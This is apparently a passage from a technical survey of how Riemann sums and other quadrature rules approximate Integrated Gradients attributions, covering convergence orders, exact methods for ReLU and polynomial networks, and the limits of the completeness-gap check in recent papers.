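One can also choose the grid points at random. The average of the integrand at $M$ independent, uniformly random points has the integral as its expected value and a typical error of $s/\sqrt M$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $h$ along the path. This requires no smoothness, but convergence is slow. With 100 random points, the typical error is 0.030 for $t^2$ and 0.047 for the integrand with the jump, compared with 0.000008 and 0.0033 for the midpoint rule with as many points. Even for the jump, matching the accuracy of ten midpoints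 takes about 200 random points.

Placing one random point in each of $m$ equal intervals reduces the typical error for $t^2$ to about $1/(3m^{3/2})$. For an integrand with a jump, the typical error is again of order $1/m$.

Random points make sense when the calculation already averages over something else. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a language model's weights rather than its inputs. The method adapts the model to a new task by training small matrices added to its layers, and uses each weight's score to decide how much capacity each layer should get. The score is the absolute value of the weight times the average gradient of the training loss as the added weights grow from zero to their actual values. To estimate it, the method draws one interior grid point at random for each mini-batch, the small group of examples in a training step, and averages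 over $M$ mini-batches. A trapezoid rule with $N$ intervals would take $N+1$ gradient evaluations per mini-batch.

They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for a weight $w$ is at most

$$\frac{|w|\,C_2}{12N^2} + c\,|w|\,B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{M}} .$$

Here $C_2$ bounds the second derivative of the gradient along the path, $B$ bounds the gradient itself, and $c$ is a constant. The first term is the trapezoid bound, and the second comes from random sampling. More mini-batches do not reduce the first term, because the random points always come from the same grid. But a coarse grid is enough, since with ten intervals and 10,000 mini-batches both terms are 0.01, apart from the constants.

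The theorem does not quite cover the paper's estimator. The printed formula for one mini-batch lacks a factor of $N-1$ that the proof uses. With $N=20$, it gives the interior of the path a weight of 1/20 instead of 19/20. The formula also takes the absolute value for each mini-batch before averaging, while the proof takes it afterwards. If the gradient is $+1$ on half the path and $-1$ on the other half, its integral is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. The proof also treats the loss as fixed, though in training it varies between mini-batches. The $1/\sqrt M$ rate holds for the estimator in the proof, but this does not guarantee the same rate for the scores that the printed formulas give.

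Janizek and colleagues use random points in a variant of their method that averages over many baselines. For each sample, they draw a baseline from the training data and a position on the path to it, so sampling the position takes no extra evaluations.

### Orders of convergence

With independent random points, the typical error is of order $1/\sqrt M$ for all the integrands below. For the other rules, the table gives the order that the smoothness of the integrand guarantees, but the error may shrink faster for a particular integrand. For example, the errors of the left and right rules are of order $1/m^2$ if a smooth integrand has the same value at both ends of the path.

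| Integrand | Example of a model | Left, right | Midpoint, trapezoid | Simpson | Gauss-Legendre, $n$ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many jumps, smooth in between | ReLU network | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1/n$ |
| Lipschitz, nothing more known | Any model with bounded second derivatives | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1/n$ |
| Continuous with finitely many kinks, smooth in between | ELU network | $1/m$ | $1/m^2$ | $1/m^2$ | $1/n^2$ |
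| Two continuous derivatives | Model with three continuous derivatives | $1/m$ | $1/m^2$ | $1/m^2$ | $1/n^2$ |
| Four continuous derivatives | Model with five continuous derivatives | $1/m$ | $1/m^2$ | $1/m^4$ | $1/n^4$ |
| Analytic | Softplus, sigmoid or GELU network | $1/m$ | $1/m^2$ | $1/m^4$ | $\rho^{-2n}$ with $\rho>1$ |
| Polynomial of degree $q$ | Polynomial of degree $q+1$ | $1/m$ | $1/m^2$ | Exact for $q\le3$, otherwise $1/m^4$ | Exact for $n\ge(q+1)/2$ |

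## Numerical tests on functions with a known answer

If an attribution has a closed form, we can measure the error of a Riemann sum directly and compare it with the theoretical bounds. The usual test computes the sum at several grid resolutions, subtracts the exact value, and plots the size of the error against $m$ with both axes logarithmic. If the error is $C/m^p$, then

$$\log(\text{error}) = \log C - p\log m,$$

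so the points lie on a straight line with slope $-p$. Belahcen and Mussard's check of the micro-player game on $x_1x_2^2$ also compares computed shares with known limits.

Measured slopes are rarely whole numbers, because the error usually contains smaller terms besides the leading one. For the integrand $t^2$, the left rule's error has size $1/(2m) - 1/(6m^2)$, and the slope between $m=10$ and $m=100$ is $-0.987$. As $m$ grows, the second term shrinks faster than the first, so the slope approaches $-1$.

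The plot helps find programming mistakes. A midpoint program that divides by $m+1$ instead of $m$ still converges to the right answer, but its slope is $-1$ instead of $-2$. If the program leaves out the factor $x_i - x'_i$, the error stops falling. The line also flattens in a correct program once the error reaches the level of rounding error, so a fit should leave out those points.

A correct slope shows that the theory holds for the test function and that the code computes the sum properly. It is not evidence that a trained network is equally smooth, because the test's designer chose the function.

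### The additive sine test

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses the function

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(x_i)$$

with a baseline of zero, so the exact attribution of feature $i$ is $\sin(x_i)$. The test draws 50,000 inputs, with each feature uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and applies the left and midpoint rules with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 intervals. The measured slopes are $-0.9967$ for the left rule and $-2.0004$ for the midpoint rule.

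Both sums have closed forms, so we can also predict these slopes. The integrand is $x_i\cos(x_it)$, and adding up the cosines gives

$$\text{midpoint sum} = \sin(x_i)\,\frac{u}{\sin u}, \qquad \text{left sum} = \sin(x_i)\,\frac{u}{\tan u} + \frac{x_i(1-\cos x_i)}{2m}, \qquad u = \frac{x_i}{2m}.$$

The factor $u/\sin u$ is about $1 + x_i^2/(24m^2)$, so with ten intervals the midpoint rule overstates every attribution by at most 0.4%. The left rule has an extra error term of order $1/m$. For a feature at $x_i=\pi$, whose exact attribution is zero, the left rule gives 0.314 with ten intervals and 0.016 with 200.

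These formulas give the following root-mean-square errors over the range of inputs:

| Intervals $m$ | Left | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.00025 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.000039 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.0000098 |
| 200 | 0.0076 | 0.0000025 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these errors has a slope of $-0.9967$ for the left rule and $-2.0004$ for the midpoint rule, close to the theoretical values of $-1$ and $-2$.

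Because the function is additive, the path does not affect the attributions, so a program that followed the wrong path would also pass the test. The paper presents the test as a check of the numerical sum, not of the learned paths that are its main subject.

For those paths, the paper uses the left rule because it is simple, although at $m=10$ its error in the sine test is about 150 times the midpoint rule's error. On a learned path, the midpoint rule would also need the positions halfway between the stored points. It would probably lose its second-order convergence rate on the paper's image classifiers, because they are ResNet-18 networks, which contain ReLUs.

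### Statistics of a large population

Functions that combine several features are a harder test. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* treats each agent in a population as a group of features and adds up the attributions within each group. Its synthetic benchmark draws five numbers between $-1$ and 1 for each agent, and compares a 30-point midpoint sum with an estimate of the random-order Shapley value from 200 random orders. The table gives the mean absolute error per agent.

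| Function | 30 midpoints | 200 random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $1.2\times10^{-13}$ | $1.2\times10^{-13}$ |
| Squares and products of pairs | $3.4\times10^{-16}$ | 0.0117 |
| Softplus of a weighted sum | $4.1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0068 |

The first two rows test the formula and the code, but not convergence. The integrand is constant for the weighted sum and linear for the quadratic function, so the midpoint rule would be exact with a single point.

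For the quadratic function, the integral and the random-order Shapley value are equal, so the 0.0117 is entirely sampling error. The two values differ for the softplus function, so the 0.0068 combines sampling error with the difference between them.

The softplus row also has a weaker reference than it could have. The paper computes the "exact" value with 10,000 midpoints, so a mistake in the formula would affect both sides of the comparison. A closed form exists. If $s$ is the weighted sum and $s_i$ is agent $i$'s part of it, the Aumann-Shapley value of agent $i$ is

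$$\phi_i = \frac{s_i}{s}\,\big(f(x)-f(0)\big).$$

The paper measures convergence on real data from 10,000 users of the social network Bluesky. The function is again $\log(1+abc)$, computed from each user's average reach, activity and resonance. The error is the sum of the absolute errors over all users, divided by the sum of the absolute exact values.

| Midpoints $m$ | Relative error |
|---|---|
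| 5 | $4.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| 10 | $1.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| 20 | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 30 | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| 50 | $4.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 100 | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 300 | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ |

From the first row to the last, $m$ grows by a factor of 60 and the error falls by a factor of about 3,600, a log-log slope of $-2.00$.

The paper uses 30 points for functions without a closed form. Its main results concern the shares of groups of users, such as the 1% with the most followers. In small samples, that group's share varies by about 3 percentage points from one random draw to the next. An integration error of 0.01% is negligible by comparison, and using 100 points would take 2.9 times as long.

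This is a sensible way to choose $m$, but the test supports the choice less than a population of 10,000 users suggests. Every user's integrand is a multiple of the same function of $t$, so the relative error is identical for all users, and testing 10,000 of them checks the quadrature no better than testing one. For the same reason, a group's fraction of the computed total is exact even with a single point. The choice of $m$ matters for other functions, such as the learned network that the paper also analyses, and their integrands may behave differently.

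One of the paper's statistics is not differentiable everywhere. It is a form of the Gini mean difference, a measure of inequality,

$$f = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}|g_i-g_j| ,$$

where $g_i$ is the sum of user $i$'s three features and $n$ is the number of users. The gradient jumps wherever two users have equal values. One might expect first-order convergence, but a single midpoint gives the exact attributions.

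The reason is that the baseline is zero, so all values at time $t$ are $t$ times their final values and the users keep the same order along the whole path. If $k_i$ is user $i$'s rank, counted from the lowest value, the derivative with respect to $g_i$ is $(2k_i-n-1)/n^2$ at every point after the start. The integrand is therefore constant, and the attribution is $g_i(2k_i-n-1)/n^2$. The integrand is also constant for any other baseline that gives all users equal values.

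The first-order error returns if the users start in a different order. Suppose that two users go from baseline values of 2 and 0 to final values of 1 and 2. They change places at $t=2/3$, and the exact attributions are $-1/12$ and $-1/6$. Ten midpoints give $-0.1$ and $-0.2$, which are 20% too large in magnitude, and 100 midpoints give $-0.085$ and $-0.17$, which are 2% too large. The paper tries a baseline of this kind, each user's values on the first day, but only with the logarithmic statistic. Its exact result for the Gini function is correct, but it depends on the path avoiding the kinks and does not extend to non-differentiable models in general.

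### Choosing the architecture to make the sum exact

One can choose a network's architecture before training so that a short sum gives the exact integral. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021). According to Feng and colleagues, the result applies to networks that have no biases and are homogeneous, meaning that $f(tx)=t\,f(x)$ for every $t\ge0$. With a baseline of zero, one forward and one backward pass then give the exact attributions, for the same reason as in a ReLU network without biases.

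Homogeneity restricts what the network can compute. Multiplying an image by two doubles the score of every class, so the predicted class cannot depend on overall brightness.

Feng and colleagues use polynomials instead, which allow any baseline. Their method, APEX, combines a special network with an integration rule that is exact for it. The network, PolyGIN, is a graph neural network, a type of model that takes as input a set of nodes with features and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each block first adds up the representations of a node and its neighbours,

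$$a_v = (1+\epsilon)h_v + \sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}h_u ,$$

where $h_v$ is the list of numbers that represents node $v$, $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\epsilon$ is a constant. The block then applies a linear map, a learned scaling of each coordinate, the activation

$$\sigma(z) = z+\theta z^2$$

with a learned $\theta$ for each coordinate, and another linear map. An ordinary network of this type, called a GIN, would use a ReLU where PolyGIN has $\sigma$.

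The number of points needed depends on the degree of the network's output as a polynomial in the input features. Each feature has degree 1. Sums, linear maps and scaling do not raise the degree, and each activation at most doubles it. After $L$ blocks, the output therefore has degree at most $2^L$, and its partial derivatives along the straight-line path are polynomials in $t$ of degree at most $2^L-1$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature with $n$ points is exact up to degree $2n-1$, so $2^{L-1}$ points are enough.

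With two blocks, for example, the highest possible power in the integrand is $t^3$, and the rule needs two points. The average of $t^3$ at 0.211 and 0.789 is 1/4, the exact integral. Feng and colleagues use four blocks in their experiments, which gives degree 15 and eight points. With eight points, the completeness gap drops to the level of rounding error in single precision (about seven significant digits). Errors in different features could cancel and leave the gap small, but the degree argument applies to each feature separately.

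The same test includes several Riemann sums for comparison, among them the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule, whose gaps shrink gradually as the number of points grows. An existing integration rule is enough to get the exact result. Captum's default of 50 Gauss-Legendre points is exact for polynomials up to degree 99, so it would also be exact for the four-block network. The degree bound shows that eight points suffice, which saves about five-sixths of the gradient evaluations.

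The polynomial network loses little accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained both kinds of network ten times on each of five datasets, with the same depth and nearly the same number of parameters:

| Dataset | Task | GIN accuracy (%) | PolyGIN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Role of a node in an artificial graph | 97.29 ± 0.77 | 96.43 ± 0.71 |
| BBBP | Whether a molecule enters the brain | 89.90 ± 1.09 | 89.85 ± 0.81 |
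| BACE | Whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme | 83.62 ± 1.19 | 84.34 ± 1.86 |
| Graph-SST2 | Sentiment of a sentence | 90.95 ± 0.20 | 90.23 ± 0.17 |
| Mutagenicity | Whether a molecule causes mutations | 81.78 ± 0.40 | 80.98 ± 0.61 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs. The losses on Graph-SST2 and Mutagenicity are too large to be chance, though both are below one percentage point. The gain on BACE is well within the noise. PolyGIN also trained for 800 passes through the data on Mutagenicity, compared with 100 for GIN, and for about twice as many passes as GIN on BA-Shapes and BBBP. Some of its accuracy may come from this extra training.

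Feng and colleagues then test the fidelity of the attributions. They scramble the features of the highest-ranked nodes and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If these nodes matter, it should fall a lot. They also measure the fall when they scramble all the other nodes instead, which should be small. On all five datasets, APEX does better on both measures than five other methods, including Integrated Gradients with 50 points.

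Exact integration does not explain this lead, because Integrated Gradients with an ordinary numerical sum had almost the same fidelity as APEX when they applied all the methods to the same trained PolyGIN models. They expected this, since both methods compute the same attribution, and credit the result to the combination of network and integration rule. But if the sum is already good enough at 50 points, exact integration saves time without changing the fidelity.

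Deeper networks need more points. Ten blocks would need 512, more than most users choose for an approximate sum. The polynomial's values can also grow very fast, since doubling the input can multiply the leading term by 65,536 at degree 16. The learned scaling helps keep the values in range, but Feng and colleagues note that it does not guarantee stability in deep networks.

The guarantee also excludes most existing networks. A single ReLU breaks it, as does the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities and appears inside the attention layers of language models. APEX therefore explains a class's score before the softmax, not its probability. Feng and colleagues also exclude batch normalisation, which seems stricter than necessary. After training, batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages, so it is a linear map plus a constant and leaves the degree unchanged. For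 a ReLU network already in use, an exact sum of this kind would require training a replacement, and the attributions would then explain the replacement's predictions.

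## Measured error on trained networks

For a trained network the exact attributions are usually unknown, so most users judge a Riemann sum by its completeness gap. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding grid points until the attributions sum to within 5% of the change in output. This check takes almost no computation, but many of the individual attributions can be badly wrong even when it passes.

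### What the completeness gap measures

Let $Q(h)$ be the result of a rule such as the midpoint rule for an integrand $h$. Every such rule is a weighted sum, so adding up the computed attributions gives the same number as applying the rule once to the sum of all integrands, $H = \sum_i h_i$. By the chain rule, $H(t)$ is the rate at which the output changes along the path, and its integral is $f(x) - f(x')$. Therefore

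$$\sum_i \hat\phi_i - \big(f(x)-f(x')\big) = Q(H) - \int_0^1 H(t)\,dt .$$

The absolute value of the left side is the completeness gap, and the right side is the quadrature error for $H$. Feng and colleagues write out the proof for the right-endpoint rule, but the same argument works for any rule that uses the same points and weights for all features.

The gap thus measures the error in only one integral, that of $H$, and $H$ can be much simpler than the integrands that sum to it. For $f = x_1 + \tfrac12(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$ on the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the integrands are $1+t$ and $-t$, so the exact attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. A left sum with $m = 10$ gives 1.45 and −0.45. Both are off by 0.05, but the gap is zero for every $m$ because $H$ equals 1 along the whole path.

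The same thing can happen in a ReLU network. On the same path, $f = \max(0, x_1-\tfrac12) - \max(0, x_2-\tfrac12)$ is zero everywhere. The exact attributions are 0.5 and −0.5, because the partial derivatives are 0 before the halfway point and 1 and −1 after it. A left sum with $m=3$ gives 1/3 and −1/3, again without any gap.

With many features, some of the errors almost certainly cancel when the attributions are summed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. If each attribution had an error of size $e$ with an independent random sign, the absolute errors would add up to $3{,}072\,e$, but the typical gap would be only $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,e$, or about $55e$. Real errors are not independent, so the factor of 55 is only illustrative.

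Users usually divide the gap by the change in output, which causes a different problem when that change is small. Suppose the true shares are 10 and −9.9, so the output changes by 0.1, and the only error is 0.05 in the first share. The relative gap is 50%, although the first share is off by only 0.5%. The relative gap can therefore be far larger than the relative errors of the shares, even though the absolute gap never exceeds the sum of their absolute errors.

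*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses WAPE, a pooled measure from forecasting, instead of averaging such ratios over inputs. WAPE divides the sum of all the gaps by the sum of all the absolute changes in output. If two inputs both have a gap of 0.01 and their outputs change by 1 and 0.001, the relative gaps are 1% and 1,000%, which average about 500%, while WAPE is 2%.

### Exact integrals for ReLU networks

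Measuring the error in each attribution requires the exact integral. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, were the first to compute it for trained networks of realistic complexity. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where the path crosses from one linear region of the network into another. The gradient is constant between neighbouring crossings, so multiplying one gradient evaluation per segment by the segment's length and summing the results gives the exact attributions.

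The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. As the input moves along a straight line, the number entering each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate. If that number goes from $a$ to $b$, it reaches zero at $t = -a/(b-a)$, which is a crossing if $t$ lies between 0 and 1. Between crossings, the output of the first layer also moves along a straight line, so the algorithm finds the second layer's crossings with the same calculation and converts them back into positions on the original path. For max pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers, the algorithm follows the largest number until another exceeds it.

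Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that scores loan applicants by age and by income in thousands of dollars. One of its outputs is $\max(0,\ -1.7\,\text{age} + \text{income} + 3)$. An applicant who goes from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50 moves the expression inside the ReLU from −1 to 2. It reaches zero after a third of the path. From there on the partial derivatives are −1.7 and 1, so the exact attributions are

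$$10 \times \tfrac23 \times (-1.7) \approx -11.33 \quad\text{for age}, \qquad 20 \times \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx 13.33 \quad\text{for income}.$$

The two exact attributions add up to 2, the change in the score. A left sum with ten points estimates them as −10.2 and 12, with errors of 1.13 and 1.33 in size, but the sum of the estimates is off by only 0.2.

The program has to cut the path wherever any unit switches, even if the output has no corner there. In the example with two ReLUs that cancel, the output is constant, so a program that cut only at corners in the output would treat the path as a single piece and might evaluate the gradient in the wrong half. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that their algorithm for ReLU networks makes all the necessary cuts.

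In the worst case, the number of pieces grows like $d^{\,l}$ for $l$ ReLU layers of $d$ units each. In practice, most units stay on or off along the whole path, so the number is manageable. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), which describes the tool that grew out of ExactLine, gives timings for three image networks. Finding the pieces on 100 lines took 21 seconds for the smallest network and 616 seconds for the largest, or about 0.2 to 6 seconds per line. Computing the gradients takes additional time.

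The 2019 version needed more than an hour for the large networks used on ImageNet, mainly because of large max-pooling layers. Storing the intermediate values often took hundreds of gigabytes. The method also requires the network to be piecewise linear, which excludes sigmoids, attention layers and softmax.

### The error when the gap looks small

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they computed the exact attributions from a black baseline and compared them with a left sum that used the number of points needed to pass the completeness check. The mean relative error was 24.95% for the small network, 24.05% for the medium one and 45.34% for the big one.

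These errors are five to nine times the 5% tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for the total. Errors of opposite sign in different pixels cancel in the total, which probably explains much of the difference. Another likely cause is that people stop at the first grid that meets the tolerance, which in a ReLU network may happen by coincidence. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw such cases even in the true error, where five points gave a very accurate result and four or six gave a very poor one.

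In a second experiment, they increased the number of points until the attributions themselves were within 5% of the exact ones. To exclude grids that were accurate by chance, they required the error to stay below 5% with one to five more points. The table gives the averages and the number of gradients the exact calculation takes.

| Network | Exact | Left | Right | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
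| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Big | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The averages for the three sums leave out cases that needed more than 1,000 points, so they underestimate the averages for all images, but they are still useful for planning. If the error shrinks roughly like $1/m$, an error of 25% means the completeness check stopped at about a fifth of the points needed, and an error of 45% means it stopped at about a ninth.

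Riemann sums require far fewer gradient evaluations than the exact method. With 92 trapezoid intervals on the small network, the total error is below 5%, even though each interval contains an average of about 28 corners. Most of the gradient jumps at these corners must therefore be small, or the errors they cause must largely cancel.

The trapezoid rule saves between 17% and 39% of the points compared with the left rule, although both are first-order for a ReLU network. The reason is a simple correction. For an integrand $h$,

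$$\text{trapezoid} = \text{left} + \frac{h(1)-h(0)}{2m} .$$

If the integrand rises overall, the left sum tends to be too low. The added term removes this bias and leaves errors that scatter around zero. The midpoint rule also lacks this bias and would probably have done about as well, but it was not in the comparison. The saving is an average, and for every network the trapezoid rule was less accurate than the left and right rules on some images.

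These experiments are stronger evidence against the stopping rule than against the sum. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's own table, a plain left sum is within 5% at a few hundred points for the images it covers, so their 2021 conclusion that the results showed sampling is insufficient is too strong. They suggest first running the exact method on a test set to learn how many points a network needs, then using a sum of that size on new inputs. This seems the best use of ExactLine where the network allows it.

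### Placing the points where the gradient changes

RiemannOpt, which Swain and Singhi propose in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, keeps the number of points fixed and moves them. They wanted an alternative to ExactLine for large image networks such as InceptionV3, the ImageNet classifier in their tests. The obstacle to using ExactLine on InceptionV3 is the network's size. Swain and Singhi argue instead that ExactLine cannot handle it because such models use operations like layer normalisation and attention, but the standard InceptionV3 has neither. It consists of convolutions, batch normalisation, ReLUs and pooling, so its class scores before the softmax are piecewise linear.

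RiemannOpt first measures how fast the gradient changes at each position on the path. For 200 correctly classified images, it computes the integrands at 128 evenly spaced points and averages the absolute differences between neighbouring points over all pixels and images. A numerical optimiser then chooses the grid that minimises the slope-based error estimate for the left rule, with this average in place of $|h'|$. The measured differences capture the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, which the exact slope misses.

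One can work out roughly where the points should go. If the grid is fine, the estimate is smallest when the density of points is proportional to $\sqrt{|h'|}$. With $n$ points it then equals

$$\frac{1}{2n}\Big(\int_0^1\sqrt{|h'(t)|}\,dt\Big)^2 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{1}{2n}\int_0^1|h'(t)|\,dt$$

for an even grid. Suppose the gradient changes 100 times as fast on one tenth of the path as on the rest. The best grid puts just over half its points on that tenth, and the estimate falls to a third. It still shrinks like $1/n$, so moving the points improves the constant and leaves the order as it was.

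For InceptionV3 on the straight-line path from black, the gradient changes fastest about a tenth of the way along, when the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise anything. Swain and Singhi also tried two other paths. The blur path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it, and the gradient changes fastest about 0.8 of the way along. The guided path depends on the gradients and avoids regions where they are large. These two methods do not compute Aumann-Shapley values, because their paths are not straight, but they have the same numerical problem.

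The optimised grid is the same for every image, so the extra computation is needed only once. The table shows the relative completeness gap on about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet images.

| Path | Grid | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Even | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Straight | Optimised | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur | Even | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
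| Blur | Optimised | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided | Even | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided | Optimised | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

Well-placed points help most on the blur path, where 16 of them do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. On the straight path, they reduce the gap by 43% at 16 points, but at 128 points the two grids are practically equal. The method therefore helps most when the user can compute only a few gradients, but a gap of 40% is still too large for anyone who needs the attribution amounts.

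Using more points, or better-chosen ones, does little to reduce the error for the guided path. Swain and Singhi suggest this is because the path depends on the number and position of the points, while their derivation assumes a fixed path.

The gap is Swain and Singhi's only evidence for greater numerical accuracy. They also report insertion scores, but these test how useful the ranking of the pixels is. They acknowledge that positive and negative errors partly offset each other in the total, but defend the gap as a helpful proxy because very inaccurate attributions will on average have a large one. This argument is reasonable for a gap of 70%, but less convincing for small gaps, given the errors that Sotoudeh and Thakur found in attributions with small gaps. RiemannOpt also chooses its grid to reduce the average error of single pixels, which the gap does not measure. A comparison with exact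 attributions on the CIFAR-10 networks would have been more informative.

### Sums that match by construction

Some methods remove the gap by replacing the predicted change in output with the observed one. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this idea to study at which layer a language model settles on its next word. The model passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from layer to layer, and a final step turns it into a probability for each possible word. The method follows a path from an average state through the hidden states of several chosen layers, and credits each stretch to the layer where it ends.

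The ordinary sum would multiply the gradient at each grid point by the length of the step. Nguyen instead credits each step with the actual difference in probability between its two ends. If $p_s$ is the probability at grid point $s$, the steps of one stretch add up to

$$(p_1-p_0)+(p_2-p_1)+\dots+(p_m-p_{m-1}) = p_m-p_0 .$$

The intermediate values cancel, so the total is correct for any number of steps $m$. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, the results with 4 and 64 steps were identical up to rounding, whereas the ordinary sum had a gap of order $1/m$ at small step counts.

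Each layer's share is exact here too, because the integral over a stretch equals the difference between the values at its ends. The share can therefore be calculated without integration, as the probability read from the layer's hidden state minus the probability read from the previous chosen one. An older tool, the logit lens, already gives these probabilities, and subtracting neighbouring ones gives the same shares for every chosen layer after the first. Nguyen also points out that the shares depend on which layers the user chooses, and that they leave out a layer's influence through the layers above it.

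Attributions to input features are different, because many features move in the same step and someone has to divide the observed change among them. Nguyen takes the idea of observed changes from IDGI, an earlier method that does this, and describes its rule as a division in proportion to each feature's predicted contribution. If $g_i$ is the partial derivative at the start of a step, $\Delta_i$ is the feature's total change and $\delta f$ is the observed change in output, then feature $i$ receives

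$$\delta f\cdot\frac{g_i\Delta_i}{\sum_j g_j\Delta_j}$$

from that step. The shares always add up to the change in output, provided that no denominator is zero, but the individual shares still depend on gradients at finitely many points.

For $f = x_1 + \tfrac12(x_1^2-x_2^2)$, the gradients already predict the change in output correctly at every step, so the rule changes nothing. With ten steps, the attributions are still 1.45 and −0.45.

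The correction can also increase the total error. For $f = x_1^2 + x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the exact attributions are 1 and 1. A left sum with ten points gives 0.9 and 1, so the gap is 0.1 and comes entirely from the first feature. The corrected sum gives 0.942 and 1.058. This closes the gap but spreads the first feature's error over both features, and the total absolute error rises from 0.1 to 0.117.

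Nguyen considers it an advantage that a step contributes nothing when the output does not change, because this filters out steps where the gradient is large but the output stays the same. With several features, this can also remove real contributions. In the network with two cancelling ReLUs, the output never changes, so both features would get 0 instead of 0.5 and −0.5.

The completeness gap is a weak check, but a large gap is a reliable warning of error. Forcing the sum to match also removes this warning, because the gap is then always zero, and the user has to compare the individual attributions at two grid resolutions instead.

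### Numbers of points in recent work

Software defaults do not guarantee accuracy. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the official implementation of Integrated Gradients switched to the trapezoid rule because of their 2019 results. Captum uses 50 Gauss-Legendre points by default, which is fewer than any of the average sample counts they found for 5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks. They did not test Gauss-Legendre quadrature, but it has no general advantage on integrands with jumps.

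Recent papers differ widely in how many points they use and how they check that number. *LIG* (2026), which traces how information flows between words inside the layers of the language model BERT, typically uses 32 points and a right-endpoint sum. BERT's activation function is smooth, so the midpoint rule would probably be much more accurate for the same number of gradients.

*GNN-VIEW* is an interactive tool, so each additional gradient makes the user wait longer. In a study of Hurricane Laura, attributions computed with four steps accounted for 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature. But across 50 random targets and the 50 with the largest prediction errors, the gap at four steps still varied considerably. The tool's developers recommend eight steps for users with a graphics processor.

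Their second check is the correlation between the attributions with $m$ and $2m$ steps. Errors that cancel between features lower this correlation, while the gap can miss them. The correlation stays the same if all attributions are too large by the same factor, but the gap reveals that error. Comparing the attribution values directly would be better still, because if the error is $c/m$, doubling the number of steps changes the result by $c/(2m)$, which is also the error that remains.

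*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* compares the amounts in this way for contributions of routes through an image network instead of input features. On 1,012 images of one class, the gap was below 1% of the change in output with only eight steps, so a user who relied on the gap would have stopped there. The paper also compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the differences were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution, and the lists of top-ranked routes overlapped by more than 90% on the vast majority of images. The 512-step values are also approximate, but if the error shrinks like $1/m$, using them as the reference understates the error at 64 steps by only an eighth.

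*XU-RS* has the most careful checks on a language model. The uncertainty it attributes is the width, between 0 and 1, of the range of probabilities for a multiple-choice answer. At first the calculation drew both the baselines and the positions on the path at random. *XU-RS* repeated it with different numbers of samples on four artificial medical questions, using SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. The table gives the medians. The last column is the distance between the lists of attributions from two runs, relative to their size.

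| Baseline | Rank correlation between runs | Completeness gap | Relative difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the training data | 0.995 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| The same question without the decisive test result | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| All zeros | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.338 |

The ranking of the words barely changed, even with the baseline of zeros, where the sum of the attributions differed from the correct total by more than half of the scale. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the amounts are right. All three gaps exceeded the limit of 0.01 that the researchers set for the median.

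They then switched to evenly refined integrals, one for each baseline. With the shortened question as the baseline, the largest gap fell to 0.000011. With 128 training prompts as baselines, they used 512 points for most and 2,048 for five, and the gap averaged 0.004 with a maximum of 0.025. Using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken 3.6 times as many gradients. The researchers checked the gap for each baseline before averaging because errors can cancel across baselines, just as they can across features. These point counts come from a single question, so they are not a general recommendation for language models.

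Low-precision arithmetic can spoil a Riemann sum even when it has enough points. Language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, and one attribution for Llama-2-7B in *XU-RS* produced non-finite values in FP16. *XU-RS* switched to BF16, which covers a wider range but keeps fewer digits, and used 32-bit numbers for the refined integrals on the smaller model.

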